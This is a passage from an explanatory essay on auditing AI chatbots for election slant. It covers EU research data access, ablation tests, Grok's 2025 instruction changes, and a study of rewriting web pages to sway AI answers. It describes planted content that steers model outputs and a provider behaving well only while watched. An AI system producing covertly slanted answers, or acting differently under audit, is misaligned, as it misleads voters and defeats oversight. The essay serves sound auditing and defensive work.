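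Article 40 of the law provides two routes to data. Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data, so it is little help with private conversations. Article 40(4) covers internal data, but only for approved researchers. According to the European Commission (2025), these researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and protect the data. They must also study risks to society covered by the law, or measures to reduce those risks, and publish their results free of charge.

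The second route, which opened in October 2025, seems to have produced no data so far. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly about social media. Around the same time, a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In September, the researcher Katrin Weller told a conference that authorities had still not approved any request (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

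Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote earlier that month that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit research group, was already using this kind of access to study Google's AI Overviews. AlgorithmWatch says only that it requested access, so Weller's account is probably right.

DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a failed application for TikTok data. The researchers applied on the day the portal opened and waited about 80 working days for an answer, which is longer than most election campaigns. The Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria, including proof of the team's independence and its plans for data security.

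Weller also noted that researchers need a separate application for each company and must work out what internal data the company holds. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but these are still superficial. The most useful records for an audit of slant would be the dates and text of changes to instructions, any rules that treat groups of users differently, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives random groups of users different versions of a product. Researchers outside Europe may apply, but the law concerns risks in the EU, so it offers little direct help with an American election.

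A provider could also run a new experiment with an independent body. The provider would switch off a suspect component, such as a set of instructions or a memory of past conversations, for a random group of users. The independent body would compare the answers without learning who the users were. Unlike a panel, this experiment could show that the component causes a slant. But the provider could behave well only while the experiment lasts, so the independent body would need to choose the start date, check which version is running and have the right to publish the results.

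### Who or what caused the slant

A slant may come from the provider's deliberate choice, an accident of training or content that outsiders planted. An auditor can narrow down the source by changing one part of the system at a time:

| Change | Likely source if the slant disappears |
|---|---|
| Turn off web search | Pages the assistant reads |
| Replace one cited page with a neutral version | That page |
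| Ask through the programming interface instead of the app | The app's instructions, filters or user data |
| Return to the previous model version | The latest round of training |

These tests can't establish intent. A provider may discover an accidental slant and decide to keep it, and an employee may add one without the company's knowledge.

Changes to Grok's instructions in 2025 show how hard it is to assign responsibility. In February, users found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had acted without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and started publishing them. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages after xAI told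 it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The company apologised and blamed a change to the software around the model.

In all three cases, outsiders could see the instructions or the behaviour but had to rely on xAI's account of who made the change and why. The May and July failures were also easy to notice because Grok was replying publicly on X. A mild slant in private conversations might have lasted much longer.

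Published instructions would help only if they matched the ones in use. An auditor can check by giving the model the published text through the programming interface and comparing its answers with the app's. Hidden instructions could explain a difference, but so could filters or user data, so the auditor could then ask the company what caused it.

Planted content is harder to identify because it can look like an ordinary web page. Zhang and Xiao tested 11 ways of rewriting pages that AI systems might read about the US and Japanese elections. When they didn't name a party to promote, rewriting rarely helped any party, partly because 92% of the American pages mentioned both main parties. When they did name one, organising the page more clearly and stressing how the party differed from its rivals helped most, while adding quotations or statistics helped less.

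The gains were small but could matter to minor parties. When the chosen party was one of Japan's three smallest, reorganising a page increased the share of answers that gave it the most words, from 2.3% to 3.5%. In the United States, rewriting one page changed the Democrats' share of the words by about 2 percentage points, less than telling the model that the user was a Democrat or a Republican did. Zhang and Xiao gave the models a fixed set of pages, so they didn't test whether a live search would find the rewritten page. They also changed only one page at a time, while a campaign could change many.

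Fact-checking a page wouldn't expose the best methods, because they don't need false claims. An auditor should save copies of cited pages during the election and look for pages that changed shortly before the answers changed. Even then, a clearly organised party website isn't necessarily an attempt to manipulate AI systems. The Japanese Communist Party may have benefited just because AI systems could access its site.

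### A workable combination

For the race between Reed and Cole, an auditor could start several months before the vote, using new accounts to ask a small set of matched questions every day and a larger set each month. The auditor would also simulate the most obvious targets of slanted answers, such as undecided voters in close districts, and would save the full answers, the cited pages, the published instructions and the model versions.

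A user panel would cover targeting that the auditor hadn't thought of. If 10,000 voters joined and 8% used a chatbot for election information, about 800 people asking five questions each would provide 4,000 answers to compare with answers from new accounts. Answers to the same person are likely to be similar. If their correlation were 0.3, the 4,000 answers would give about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. That would be enough to detect a tilt of a little over 3 points across the whole panel, but in a group that makes up a tenth of the panel, the tilt would have to be about 10 points to be detected. If either test found a slant, the auditor would change one part of the system at a time and ask the provider or a regulator for the relevant records.

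This combination would probably catch a strong slant that reaches many users, or a mild one that lasts for months. It could easily miss a mild slant aimed at a few hundred voters in a local race, where persuasion is most effective and a panel might have no members. It would also miss slant that the operator directs only at people unlikely to join a panel. If a slant began on the final weekend, the auditor might detect it within a day or two, but many people would already have voted.
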